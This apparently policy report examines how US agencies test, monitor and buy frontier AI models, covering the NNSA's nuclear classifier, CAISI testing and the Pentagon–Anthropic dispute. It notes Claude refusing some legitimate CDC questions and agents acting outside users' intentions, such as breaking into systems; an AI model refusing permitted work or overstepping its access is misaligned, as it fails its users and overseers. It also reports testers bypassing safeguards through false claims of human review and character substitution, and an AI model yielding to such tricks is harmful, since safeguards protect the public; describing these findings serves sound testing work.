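The outside assessor is still only a proposal, made by Mingyan Liu for the Federation of American Scientists. Liu's candidates for the role include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which already do AI and cybersecurity work for the agencies involved. But these centers depend on government contracts and might hesitate to tell the NSA that its benchmark was wrong.

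### The nuclear tests of Claude

The NNSA began testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, six months before Biden's memorandum called for such tests. Agency staff red-teamed the model, looking for ways people could misuse it to develop weapons.

Anthropic used its partnership with Amazon's cloud business to prepare Claude for government use. Anthropic believed no frontier model had run in a top secret environment before, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (November 2024). The pilot was to continue until February 2025 so that the National Nuclear Security Administration could also test Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

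Officials learned things from these tests that Anthropic could not have told them, because government scientists could compare Claude's answers with secrets the company did not have.

Anthropic still had to offer the models to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), and it did not say in its public account whether the agency held the weights or could remove the safeguards. Both models were already on sale when the NNSA tested them, so the results came too late to affect their release. Anthropic planned to share the findings with scientific laboratories but did not disclose them publicly, so outsiders can't tell whether the NNSA found the models harmless or alarming.

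### A classifier built from secret knowledge

After a year of testing, the NNSA and Anthropic began working on prevention. According to Anthropic's 2025 account, the NNSA drew up a list of indicators to distinguish conversations about building nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy, and set the list's classification level so that Anthropic's team could see it. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, a program that labels conversations much as a spam filter labels email.

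Ideally, the NNSA would have checked the classifier on real conversations, but Anthropic had to protect its users' data. The company instead took example prompts from the NNSA and generated artificial ones, some harmful and some benign. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked the labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the cycle.

In preliminary testing, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms, and labeled 96.2 percent of all prompts correctly. With no false alarms, every error was a missed harmful prompt. These misses were 5.2 percent of the harmful prompts and 3.8 percent of all prompts, so the harmful share of the test set was 3.8 divided by 5.2, or about 73 percent. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* put the number of prompts at more than 300.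 A set of exactly 300 would have contained about 219 harmful prompts, of which the classifier would have missed about 11, and only 81 benign ones.

The classifier's clean result on 81 benign prompts is encouraging, but it could still raise many false alarms. A classifier that wrongly flags 3 percent of harmless conversations would have about a one in twelve chance of making no mistakes on 81 of them. Even a small error rate matters, because nearly everyone who mentions nuclear weapons to a chatbot is harmless. If users held 100,000 innocent conversations on the subject and 10 dangerous ones, a classifier that wrongly flagged 1 percent of the innocent ones would raise 1,000 false alarms while catching nine or ten real cases.

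Anthropic saw false alarms once it applied the classifier to a share of Claude's traffic. During a period of news about nuclear weapons in the Middle East, the classifier flagged conversations that only discussed current events. A second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught harmful test prompts from Anthropic employees who did not know it was running.

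Most of the new knowledge in this case passed from the government to the company. Officials could confirm that the labels on artificial prompts matched their own judgment, but the public evidence of the classifier's performance on real users comes only from Anthropic. Still, this is the best-documented case of classified knowledge changing a commercial model's protections, and the NNSA made it possible by writing something that uncleared engineers could use.

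### OpenAI's models at Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory, which belongs to the NNSA and designed the first atomic bombs, says it had already worked with OpenAI on AI safety and assessed the reasoning of OpenAI's o1 model when the two announced a wider partnership in January 2025. They planned to put OpenAI's models on Venado, a supercomputer that the laboratory would move to a classified network and share with the Livermore and Sandia laboratories. By August, Venado was running the newer o3 model for national security research (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025).

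A model can run on a separate network only if its weights are stored there, so this arrangement removed the main technical obstacle to a classified test. Scientists could include secret material in their questions without sending it to OpenAI's servers. But the laboratory installed o3 to speed up research, and OpenAI had released the model to the public months earlier.

Daily use can still teach officials a lot. A physicist who spends weeks applying o3 to weapons problems will learn where it helps and where it makes mistakes, perhaps more reliably than someone with a list of test questions. This comes close to measuring how much a model can do when its user adds secret data, as Caleb Withers wanted governments to do. For that experience to count as a safety test, someone has to record it, compare it with the developer's claims and send it to an official who can act on it. There is no public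 evidence that this happened at Los Alamos, or that anything learned on Venado changed a decision about o3.

The laboratories also have a growing interest in working with developers, and may not want to embarrass a company they hope to build their next model with. According to CSIS, Congress gave the Energy Department $150 million in 2025 for the laboratories to work with industry on new AI models, to which they can contribute decades of scientific data and simulations of nuclear reactions.

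### CAISI's agreements and the testing taskforce

CAISI's tests cover more companies. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* outlines the center's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Developers frequently give the center models with reduced or removed safeguards. The agreements allow tests in classified environments, and evaluators from other agencies may take part.

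Those agencies also give feedback through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, a group of government specialists in AI and national security. The AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, set it up in November 2024. CAISI is a civilian office that employs people who know how to test models but few who know weapons secrets, and the taskforce partly makes up for this. A nuclear scientist on the taskforce can point out that a test misses the hard part of a problem, but may not be able to explain why.

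NIST's wording about CAISI's more than 40 evaluations covers assessments both before and after release, although PYMNTS described them all as pre-release tests. NIST did not break the total down, so outsiders do not know how many evaluations used classified questions, how many models CAISI tested more than once, or how long it had to test each one.

One published result suggests that the tests were more than a formality. *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (SecureWorld, 2026) reports that government testers working with Anthropic found two ways to get around its safeguards, by claiming that a human had already reviewed a request and by substituting characters in the text. Anthropic then fixed both flaws. Finding them took skill and access but apparently no state secrets, so the example supports government testing more than classified testing.

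CAISI has had trouble keeping people who could do such work. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, gave up Anthropic shares and moved across the country to become its director. SecureWorld reports that he lost the job after four days because White House officials objected to his ties to Anthropic. Their concern about a conflict of interest was reasonable in principle, but a government that rules out people with such ties will have few candidates who understand frontier models from having worked on them.

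The reported June 2026 order to stop publishing did not end CAISI's internal work, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. But if CAISI has since found that a developer made a false claim, outsiders may never hear of it.

### Tests that need nobody's permission

Officials depend least on a developer when its model's weights are public. The Chinese company DeepSeek releases its weights, so CAISI could download them and run whatever tests it liked. CAISI published evaluations in September 2025 and May 2026. Officials had a motive to find fault, and Budd praised CAISI for helping businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. But anyone who doubts the findings can download the same weights and repeat the tests, which no outsider can do with an unreleased American model. The White House has excluded open-weight models from the new testing program, even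 though the government could examine them most thoroughly.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok itself. Dille (2026) reported in November, in *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*, that the chatbots' safeguards failed to stop GAO investigators from developing detailed terrorist attack plans that the GAO considered viable.

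A finding of this kind gives Congress and the public information about commercial safeguards that does not come from the companies. But it arrives only after release, when many people may already have found the same weaknesses. Testing a chatbot's safeguards also cannot show what the model would do for a foreign state that had stolen its weights and removed the safeguards. Officials need deeper access to learn that, and before release only the developer can give it.

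### Decisions made before the tests were ready

In June 2026 the government intervened twice in the release of American models. It published no test results to justify either intervention.

The first case was the ban on foreign nationals using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which apparently followed another company's warning about their safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in three phone calls with officials that the bypass did not remove the models' guardrails, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*. David Sacks replied that Anthropic had prioritized keeping its consumer model on sale over safety.

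A good government laboratory could have settled this technical disagreement by reproducing the bypass and measuring what it unlocked, and perhaps one did so in secret. On the public evidence, officials had a warning from one company and a denial from another. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reports that they restored access after weeks of negotiation. Officials no longer relied on Anthropic's account, but they may have been relying on a competitor's.

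Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time Washington had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. Officials were still building their framework for testing new models, so the request cannot have been based on tests under the finished framework, though CAISI or the NSA may have tested GPT-5.6 under earlier arrangements. OpenAI released the model to the public in July.

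The NSA had direct experience of Anthropic's models by then. In late April, it and CAISI could use Mythos Preview, an early version of the model, while CISA could not, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). Defense One, citing the New York Times, reported that the NSA has since used Mythos to test the defenses of US military networks and has evaluated how well it finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. An agency that tries a model on real networks has little need to rely on the company's claims about the model's hacking ability. But parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during the June dispute, so even its experts can't count on having a model to test.

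The new program might give officials steadier access, but outsiders cannot read its terms. Fortune (2026) reported that the White House showed developers a draft on 4 August and planned to keep the framework from the public. Outsiders may therefore be unable to find out whether the NSA will receive weights or only query access, and whether developers must remove the safeguards. Secrecy could also reduce the number of models that officials see. According to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026), people in the industry worried that companies left out of the briefing would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about.

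### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain set up its AI Security Institute in 2023, and leading developers have voluntarily let it test models before release. The institute is a civilian body, but British intelligence benefits from its access. In April 2026 the NSA's British counterparts said they could use Mythos, an American model with powerful hacking abilities, through the institute, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). At the time, CISA did not have access to the model.

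A government can have its own testers and still depend on others for access to models, as Britain does. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, adds that a British official confirmed the report and that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute and made it available only to a set of US organizations. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute.

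An American official said Washington wanted to secure US systems before the models went to partners. This makes some sense, because a model that can find unknown flaws in software is dangerous until someone repairs those flaws, and each additional user could leak it. But British hospitals and banks run much of the same software, and their defenders lose time if they hear of the flaws later. Britain's institute also has a longer record of such testing than the NSA's new program, so the delay could deprive American officials of a useful second opinion.

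On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had withdrawn the request, leaving developers free to give Britain early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) repeated the report without confirmation from the White House or the companies. If the report is right, the restriction lasted only weeks. During that time, British officials had to rely on Anthropic or the US government to learn what Mythos 5.1 could do. More money and better testers would not have helped them, though a legal right to test models sold in Britain might have, for any model that a company wanted to sell there.

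### What evidence would settle the point

The most direct evidence would come from comparing developers' predictions with officials' results. Before each test, the developer could give the agency a sealed prediction of its model's scores, which the agency would open after running its own test. If the two nearly always agreed, officials would have confirmed that the company was honest, which is useful, but learned little else about the model. Close agreement would not prove the tests useless, however, because developers might predict more carefully when they expected a check. Frequent disagreement would support the claim that tests give officials independent knowledge. An agency could publish the number of mismatches without revealing any test questions.

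In a second comparison, government chemists could check whether the questions need to be secret by giving a classified test to the models that Scale has already run through DualChem and comparing the rankings. If the order were almost the same, officials could do most of their testing in the open and keep the secret test for doubtful cases. If a model with a mediocre DualChem score excelled at the steps that matter for a chemical weapon, supporters of classified evaluation would have a strong argument.

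Officials could also publish a short record of each evaluation, stating whether it came before release, whether the testers had the weights and a version without safeguards, and whether the result changed what anyone did. The NNSA's 2024 pilot would be a good place to start, because the model it tested, Claude 3 Sonnet, is long out of date. A summary without the nuclear details would still show whether the government's scientists found something Anthropic did not expect.

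## Whether threat intelligence reaches developers

Model tests give officials knowledge that companies hold, while threat intelligence should go from the agencies that watch foreign spies to the developers whose models those spies want. In June 2026, Trump told officials to form partnerships that may include sharing this intelligence. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked better sharing of threat and incident information as the second most important of their priorities for AI security. The public record so far contains many reports from developers, a few government advisories and guides, and hardly anything about private warnings.

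### How a secret report becomes a warning

In a hypothetical case, the NSA intercepts messages in which a foreign intelligence officer discusses recruiting a technician at a data center that an American developer rents.

The NSA has to collect intelligence on a threat before it can warn developers, and agencies mostly collect what their leaders ask for. Mitch and colleagues recommended reviewing the national list of intelligence priorities to ensure that threats to developers rank high enough. In the 2026 memorandum, the White House told the Director of National Intelligence to prioritize intelligence on foreign AI technologies, uses and policies that threaten the United States. An agency following this instruction would learn a lot about Chinese models, but might learn of plots against American developers only by chance.

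Suppose the NSA intercepts a foreign intelligence officer's messages about a technician at an AI developer. An analyst classifies the report, because anyone who read it could work out whose messages the NSA can intercept. The agency must then decide whether warning the developer is worth the risk. If the developer suddenly moves the technician to another job, the officer may guess why and change phones. The agency would lose its source while the developer got the benefit, so the agency has a reason to wait.

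It may also be unclear which agency should contact a developer. People interviewed by Mitch and colleagues complained that companies had a confusing number of contacts in government. The researchers wanted one lead agency. The White House asked agencies only to coordinate their dealings with industry "when practicable".

Next, an editor writes a tearline, a version of the report that omits sources and methods. It might read: "Foreign intelligence services are trying to recruit technicians at data centers that host AI models." Anyone at the developer could read this, but a company with hundreds of technicians at a dozen sites would not know which site to check. The name of the site would help most but is also the detail most likely to expose the source. Broad assessments lose less in this editing. The agency could say that a foreign state has made stealing model weights a priority without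 revealing which messages it read.

If the company had a cleared employee, the agency could name the site. Mitch and colleagues note that Google and Microsoft already take part in classified sharing, while newer developers may lack the facilities for it. Finally, the developer's security team has to act on the warning, for example by checking who has entered the server rooms at odd hours. The team can't do this if the warning is too vague to suggest what to check. Agencies do not publish how long any of these stages takes, so outsiders cannot tell which one causes the most delay.

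### What the agencies have delivered

The NSA set up its AI Security Center in 2023 and has since renamed it the Super Intelligence Security Center. According to the NSA web page *Super Intelligence Security Center*, the center's mission is to promote secure AI in national security systems and among defense contractors. The center also promises "Intel-Driven collaboration" with industry, but it is unclear whether its mission covers developers without defense contracts. According to reports cited by Horizon, the center is also helping a military task force study how to run commercial models on the most highly classified systems.

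Most of the center's visible output is guidance. On 20 October 2026 the NSA (2026) announced ten practices, written with CAISI, CISA and others, for handling incidents in which AI agents act outside their users' intentions during training or testing. An agent might, for example, break into another system or move sensitive data somewhere it should not be. Developers can use this advice, but it concerns the behavior of their own models and does not identify who is spying on them.

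CISA works with AI companies through its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership between government and industry. CISA's *JCDC AI Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) describes a process that begins when a company reports an incident or a software flaw. CISA's staff sort the reports by urgency, analyze them, add information from other sources, and publish the result or pass it on. A developer would therefore learn something that only the government knew if CISA's staff added it during this process. Mitch and colleagues noted that the playbook covers incidents and flaws, and suggested extending it to signs of an attack, such as the internet addresses that hackers use.

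The group has also run exercises with AI companies, and a security chief at Stability AI, which makes image generators, praised the partnership in a CISA press release, but neither fact shows that a company received a warning. CISA may now struggle to do even this work. According to Horizon, by June 2026 it had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director.

The FBI investigates break-ins and shares threat reports with operators of critical infrastructure through its membership program, InfraGard. The FBI has no publicly described program for AI developers, and its best-known contribution is an advisory on distillation issued with the NSA and CISA in September 2026.

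Trump's AI Action Plan proposed an information-sharing center for AI in July 2025, but the center was still in development the following February. Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, told reporters that month that talks with industry were continuing and that he did not know when they would finish, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive quoted him as wanting "to get that relationship right".

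IT-ISAC, an existing information-sharing center for the technology industry, argued in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* that the government should use the centers it already has. IT-ISAC has an obvious interest in that answer, but some evidence supports caution. Mitch and colleagues cite a 2019 survey of technology staff who used threat intelligence, in which only 17 percent named such a center as their main source and at most 18 percent named a government program.

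The White House moved faster on software flaws. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the White House announced a group for sharing information about these flaws, as the June 2026 order had called for. Hospitals and banks stand to gain a lot from the group, but developers will mostly supply information to it.

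### The program for defense contractors

Under the 2026 memorandum, developers may get technical support similar to what defense contractors receive. Mitch and colleagues describe the sharing program that the Defense Department already runs for those contractors.

| | Defense contractors | Developers under the 2026 memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Who can join | Companies that supply the military | "Willing" companies, with no published criteria |
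| Threat reports | Classified and unclassified | Agencies may share them |
| Practical help | Free forensics and analysis of malicious software | Agencies may offer similar support |
| What companies send back | Signs of attack, which the program shares without naming the company; many contracts also require breach reports within 72 hours | Nothing required |

The Defense Department can require contractors to report breaches because they hold its information. Model weights belong to the developer, so the department cannot require the same of a developer that does no military work. Agencies could offer developers the free services that contractors receive, but they would still not get the reports that companies prefer not to send. A developer could also gain access to the existing program by taking a defense contract, which gives it one more reason to sell to the military.

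### What developers tell the government

Information from developers is much easier to find. Sandra Joyce, who runs Google's threat intelligence group, testified to a House subcommittee on 4 June 2026 about how AI is changing cybersecurity (Joyce (2026), in *Testimony of Sandra Joyce*). The group also publishes regular reports on AI misuse, and according to Google Cloud, one of them covers attempts to copy models using their answers. OpenAI has published reports on malicious users since at least early 2025.

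At the same hearing, Chris Meserole spoke for the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. He said in *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026) that hackers linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used advanced AI agents at every stage of an attack, from scouting a target to removing its data. Developers are well placed to see such attacks because some hackers use their models, while an intelligence agency might see the same attack only when it reached a victim's network.

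The forum's members share information about threats and flaws through a private channel, and many developers also have voluntary channels to the government. Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what antitrust and export control law lets companies tell each other, and on when information they give an agency might become public. For example, two competitors that compare lists of suspicious customers and agree to cut them off could appear to be dividing up a market.

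In 2025, the main law protecting companies that share information about cyberattacks was about to expire. Mitch and colleagues asked Congress to update it and make clear that it covered AI. Meserole's request suggests that companies still had legal doubts a year later.

Some proposals for two-way sharing are mainly meant to inform the government. The Center for Data Innovation's *Federal Government Should Partner with Frontier AI Labs on Cybersecurity Defense* (April 2026) called for shared threat intelligence pipelines to give agencies early insight into new attack techniques.

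The public record probably exaggerates the imbalance, though, because developers get good publicity for exposing foreign hackers, while an agency may lose a source if it describes a private warning.

### Distillation

Distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers, illustrates both directions. Some rivals also try to extract the better model's step-by-step reasoning to teach their own model how to reach an answer. Distillation is common and legitimate when the better model's owner allows it, but the leading American developers forbid competitors from distilling their models.

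Meserole gives two reasons why a rival copying an AI model became a security concern. A foreign state could get better hacking tools sooner, and the copy gains the original's abilities without its safeguards. If the rival releases the copy openly, criminals can use it too.

Early in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese companies including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of copying their models on a large scale, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The White House followed with the same accusation in a memo on 23 April. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that the campaigns used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", as quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'*. The Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander". The White House also promised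 to share information with American developers and help them coordinate, according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*.

On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published the fullest public warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies named six Chinese companies, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three above, and listed the versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok that the companies had allegedly copied. The agencies placed no restrictions on sharing the warning, so a developer could give it to every engineer.

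The agencies said the companies avoid detection by buying access through resellers known as "transfer stations", sharing subscriptions among teams and switching automatically to another route when a developer blocks one. A rival that divided 10 million questions evenly among 20,000 accounts would send only 500 from each, which could pass for the activity of a busy customer. If the accounts were spread across several developers and cloud providers, each would see even less of the pattern.

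They recommended three defenses:

- looking for signs such as new accounts that immediately use all the capacity they can
- subtly changing the answers to suspected copiers, so that the data is less useful for training
- comparing suspicious activity across developers, cloud providers and resellers.

Under the second defense, a developer that wrongly suspects an honest customer would give that customer worse answers, and the customer might never find out.

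Distillation is an odd subject for the government's main public warning, because it happens on the developers' own servers, where they can see much of it. The agencies could add who was behind the accounts and how campaigns against different companies were connected. They also judged that the Chinese government was probably aware of the copying, which a developer would find hard to establish from its logs. But they did not say how much of their evidence came from intelligence and how much from developers. If most of it came from developers, the advisory largely repeated what they had told the government, with an official endorsement. A developer could then cite that endorsement as independent support for its original claim.

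### No public case of a warning that changed a developer's defenses

No agency or developer appears to have publicly described a government warning about spies or hackers that led a developer to change how it protects its models. Mitch and colleagues sketched an exchange over fraudulent emails only as an illustration. The September advisory may have prompted changes, but no developer has been publicly linked to any, and Google Cloud gives much the same advice about monitoring for copying.

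The closest examples of threat intelligence reaching a developer are Anthropic's nuclear classifier and the gaps that government testers found in the company's safeguards. Both came from testing and concerned what a user could get from a model, so they are weak evidence of whether a developer would hear of a plan to steal its model's weights.

Successful warnings might well stay secret, because disclosing one would require the developer to admit a weakness and might reveal how the agency knew about it. But the agencies could publish how many warnings they gave developers each year, how long a typical warning took to arrive and how often the recipient acted on it. These figures would not expose any source if the agencies combined enough cases that nobody could pick out a single company.

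### What warnings do for officials

Even a steady flow of good warnings from government would mainly inform developers about threats. Officials would still have to ask a developer, or run a test, to learn what its next model can do.

Government officials who share threat intelligence with an AI developer might learn about the company's security from its response. If an agency asks whether an internet address appears in the developer's logs, and the developer takes three weeks to answer or has no logs to search, officials have found a weakness that the company would not announce publicly. This depends on the company answering honestly.

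Warnings can also make the company more dependent on the government. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* lists threat intelligence and lucrative contracts among the incentives the government uses to influence companies whose technology it cannot build itself. A developer that values the warnings may hesitate to quarrel with the people who send them. If a dispute led agencies to end its contracts, the warnings could continue only under a waiver provided for in the 2026 memorandum. These waivers last up to a year, and agencies must report them to two White House advisers.

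Intelligence may also change how developers see their foreign rivals. In the September advisory, the agencies concluded that distillation was the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, citing the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But how much the companies copied does not show how well they would have done without copying, which an American developer needs to know to judge how far ahead it is. American developers also have a commercial reason to believe that their competitors succeed by cheating, so they may not examine the claim closely.

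Outsiders can check threat intelligence when it is public. In a public advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI wrote that DeepSeek had copied a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. The list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September 2025, after that period and about eight months after R1 came out. The agencies may have been thinking of later versions of V3, but the dates as printed cannot all be right. If officials had made the same claim in a classified briefing, Anthropic's cleared staff might have noticed the error, but they would have had little reason to argue on DeepSeek's behalf, and DeepSeek's engineers would never have heard the claim.

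## AI companies as suppliers to classified agencies

Officials who buy a frontier model for secret work can try it on real problems every day, long after formal testing ends. Supporters of classified channels expect this to teach the government about the model and give it leverage over a company that wants to keep a valuable customer. Critics think the company gains the leverage, because an agency that builds its work around one model cannot easily question or leave its supplier. In 2026 the Pentagon did leave Anthropic after a public quarrel, and the lawsuits exposed details that classified suppliers normally keep private.

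### How a commercial model reaches a classified network

A customer doing classified work needs a copy of the model in an accredited cloud, meaning data centers that officials have approved for secret material. Anthropic relied on other firms for this, making a deal in 2024 with Amazon's cloud business and Palantir, which sells data analysis software to armed forces and spy agencies. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) reports that the two partners ran the platforms and cloud services that hosted Claude. Until the dispute, Claude was one of very few language models approved for the Pentagon's classified networks.

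Analysts want to use AI models with secret documents, but a model trained on all of an agency's files might reveal any of them to any user, which would defeat the need-to-know rule. German describes the usual solution, retrieval-augmented generation. Suppose an analyst who works on Iraq asks how many American warships are in the Persian Gulf. The software searches a library that holds only documents this analyst may read, adds the relevant passages to the question and sends everything to the model. Afterwards the system can delete the exchange. If the analyst asks for the names of informants in China, the software finds nothing, because the library contains no such documents.

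Government users may also need a different version of the model. In 2025 the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused to answer some of the agency's questions until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. National security users have had their own versions, called Claude Gov, since March 2025.

The fullest public account of who controlled these versions is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), from one of Anthropic's lawsuits.

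| Question | Claude on military systems |
|---|---|
| Can Anthropic read the users' prompts? | No |
| Does a safety monitor watch them? | Yes, but it only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see, and it cannot block anything |
| Can Anthropic change or shut down an installed model? | No; it has to train a new model and offer it as a replacement |
| Who tests the replacement? | The cloud providers and the Pentagon, without Anthropic's supervision |
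| What enforces the usage terms? | Only the contract |

Much of this comes from a court declaration by Anthropic's head of public sector business. The company had an obvious interest in showing that it could not interfere, but the government offered no evidence to rebut the declaration.

Governments usually depend on AI companies' accounts of their models, but classified work reverses this dependence. The Pentagon could see how Claude performed on secret tasks, while Anthropic had to rely on what the Pentagon chose to report. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive hacking, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. They still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without human control. If an officer had broken either rule, Anthropic would probably have learned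 of it only from a leak or an admission.

### Four agreements and one model

The main steps in the Pentagon's purchases were these:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Intelligence and defense agencies begin using Claude |
| March 2025 | The Pentagon begins using Claude Gov through Anthropic's partners |
| June 2025 | Officials approve Claude for sensitive but unclassified government data |
| July 2025 | The Pentagon awards Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million |
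| August 2025 | Anthropic announces an agreement to supply all three branches of government |
| December 2025 | The Pentagon launches GenAI.mil, its own chatbot platform for unclassified work |
| May 2026 | The Pentagon announces agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks |

Google, OpenAI and xAI also received Pentagon agreements of up to $200 million each in mid-2025. These sums are ceilings, so they do not show how much the Pentagon spent.

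Four agreements did not give the Pentagon four models for secret work. Emil Michael, its technology chief, later admitted that it had been "solely reliant on one model", and called this a mistake regardless of the dispute, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. (Los Alamos had OpenAI's o3 on a classified machine by August 2025, but that laboratory belongs to the Energy Department.)

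The approval process probably contributed to this reliance. Officials took 18 months to vet Anthropic for its Top Secret facility clearance, about three times the official average for 2020. Slow vetting keeps out unsuitable suppliers, but it also protects the first company approved from competition. By the time an agency wants a competitor's model, its staff may have spent a year building their work around the one they have.

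### The quarrel over two prohibited uses

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told the company to drop all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the prohibitions on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Anthropic gave technical reasons as well as moral ones. It believed Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons without human supervision, given the consequences of a mistake. It also thought existing surveillance law was not written for what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

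The Pentagon answered that Congress and military commanders decide what the armed forces may do. Michael also objected to how exceptions would work, saying that Anthropic's leaders had told him on 4 December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for permission. If that is accurate, the objection is strong, since a commander in the middle of an operation cannot wait for a company's permission. In the order, Lin treated this as Michael's description of an offer to allow exceptions, and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions.

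The Pentagon became more suspicious after an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael wrote that the question raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Anthropic suggested that he had misunderstood, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the use.

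On 9 January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI include an "any lawful use" clause. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions, even though the first threat implied that Claude was too dangerous to use.

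Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal at about the same time. In an internal memo that the press obtained, Amodei dismissed the protections in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". Outsiders could not judge his claim without seeing the full contract.

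Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March, relying on a four-page memo in which Michael described Anthropic as hostile and its models as a "black box". On 4 March, the day the notice reached Anthropic, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, saying they were "very close". On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

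The dispute also affected agencies that had no part in it. The NNSA, whose scientists had tested Claude against nuclear secrets, paused work it funded that used Anthropic's models and issued stop-work orders to the company. It is unclear whether this interrupted the nuclear safety work. An agency that examines a developer's models can apparently lose contact with the developer because of a dispute over another agency's contract.

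### Two designations and two rulings

Hegseth had used two different laws, and on 9 March Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

| | Defense procurement law, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
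| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Early ruling | Lin suspended the designation on 26 March | Judges refused to suspend it on 8 April |
| Decision | Struck down on 27 August | Upheld 2–1 on 25 September |

Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, which the government conceded had no legal basis. She pointed out that officials had changed their explanation during the case. In mid-March, Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. A week later, he wrote only about the risk in new versions. By summer, government lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might "poison" a future version, and had conceded that its technology was no riskier than any other company's.

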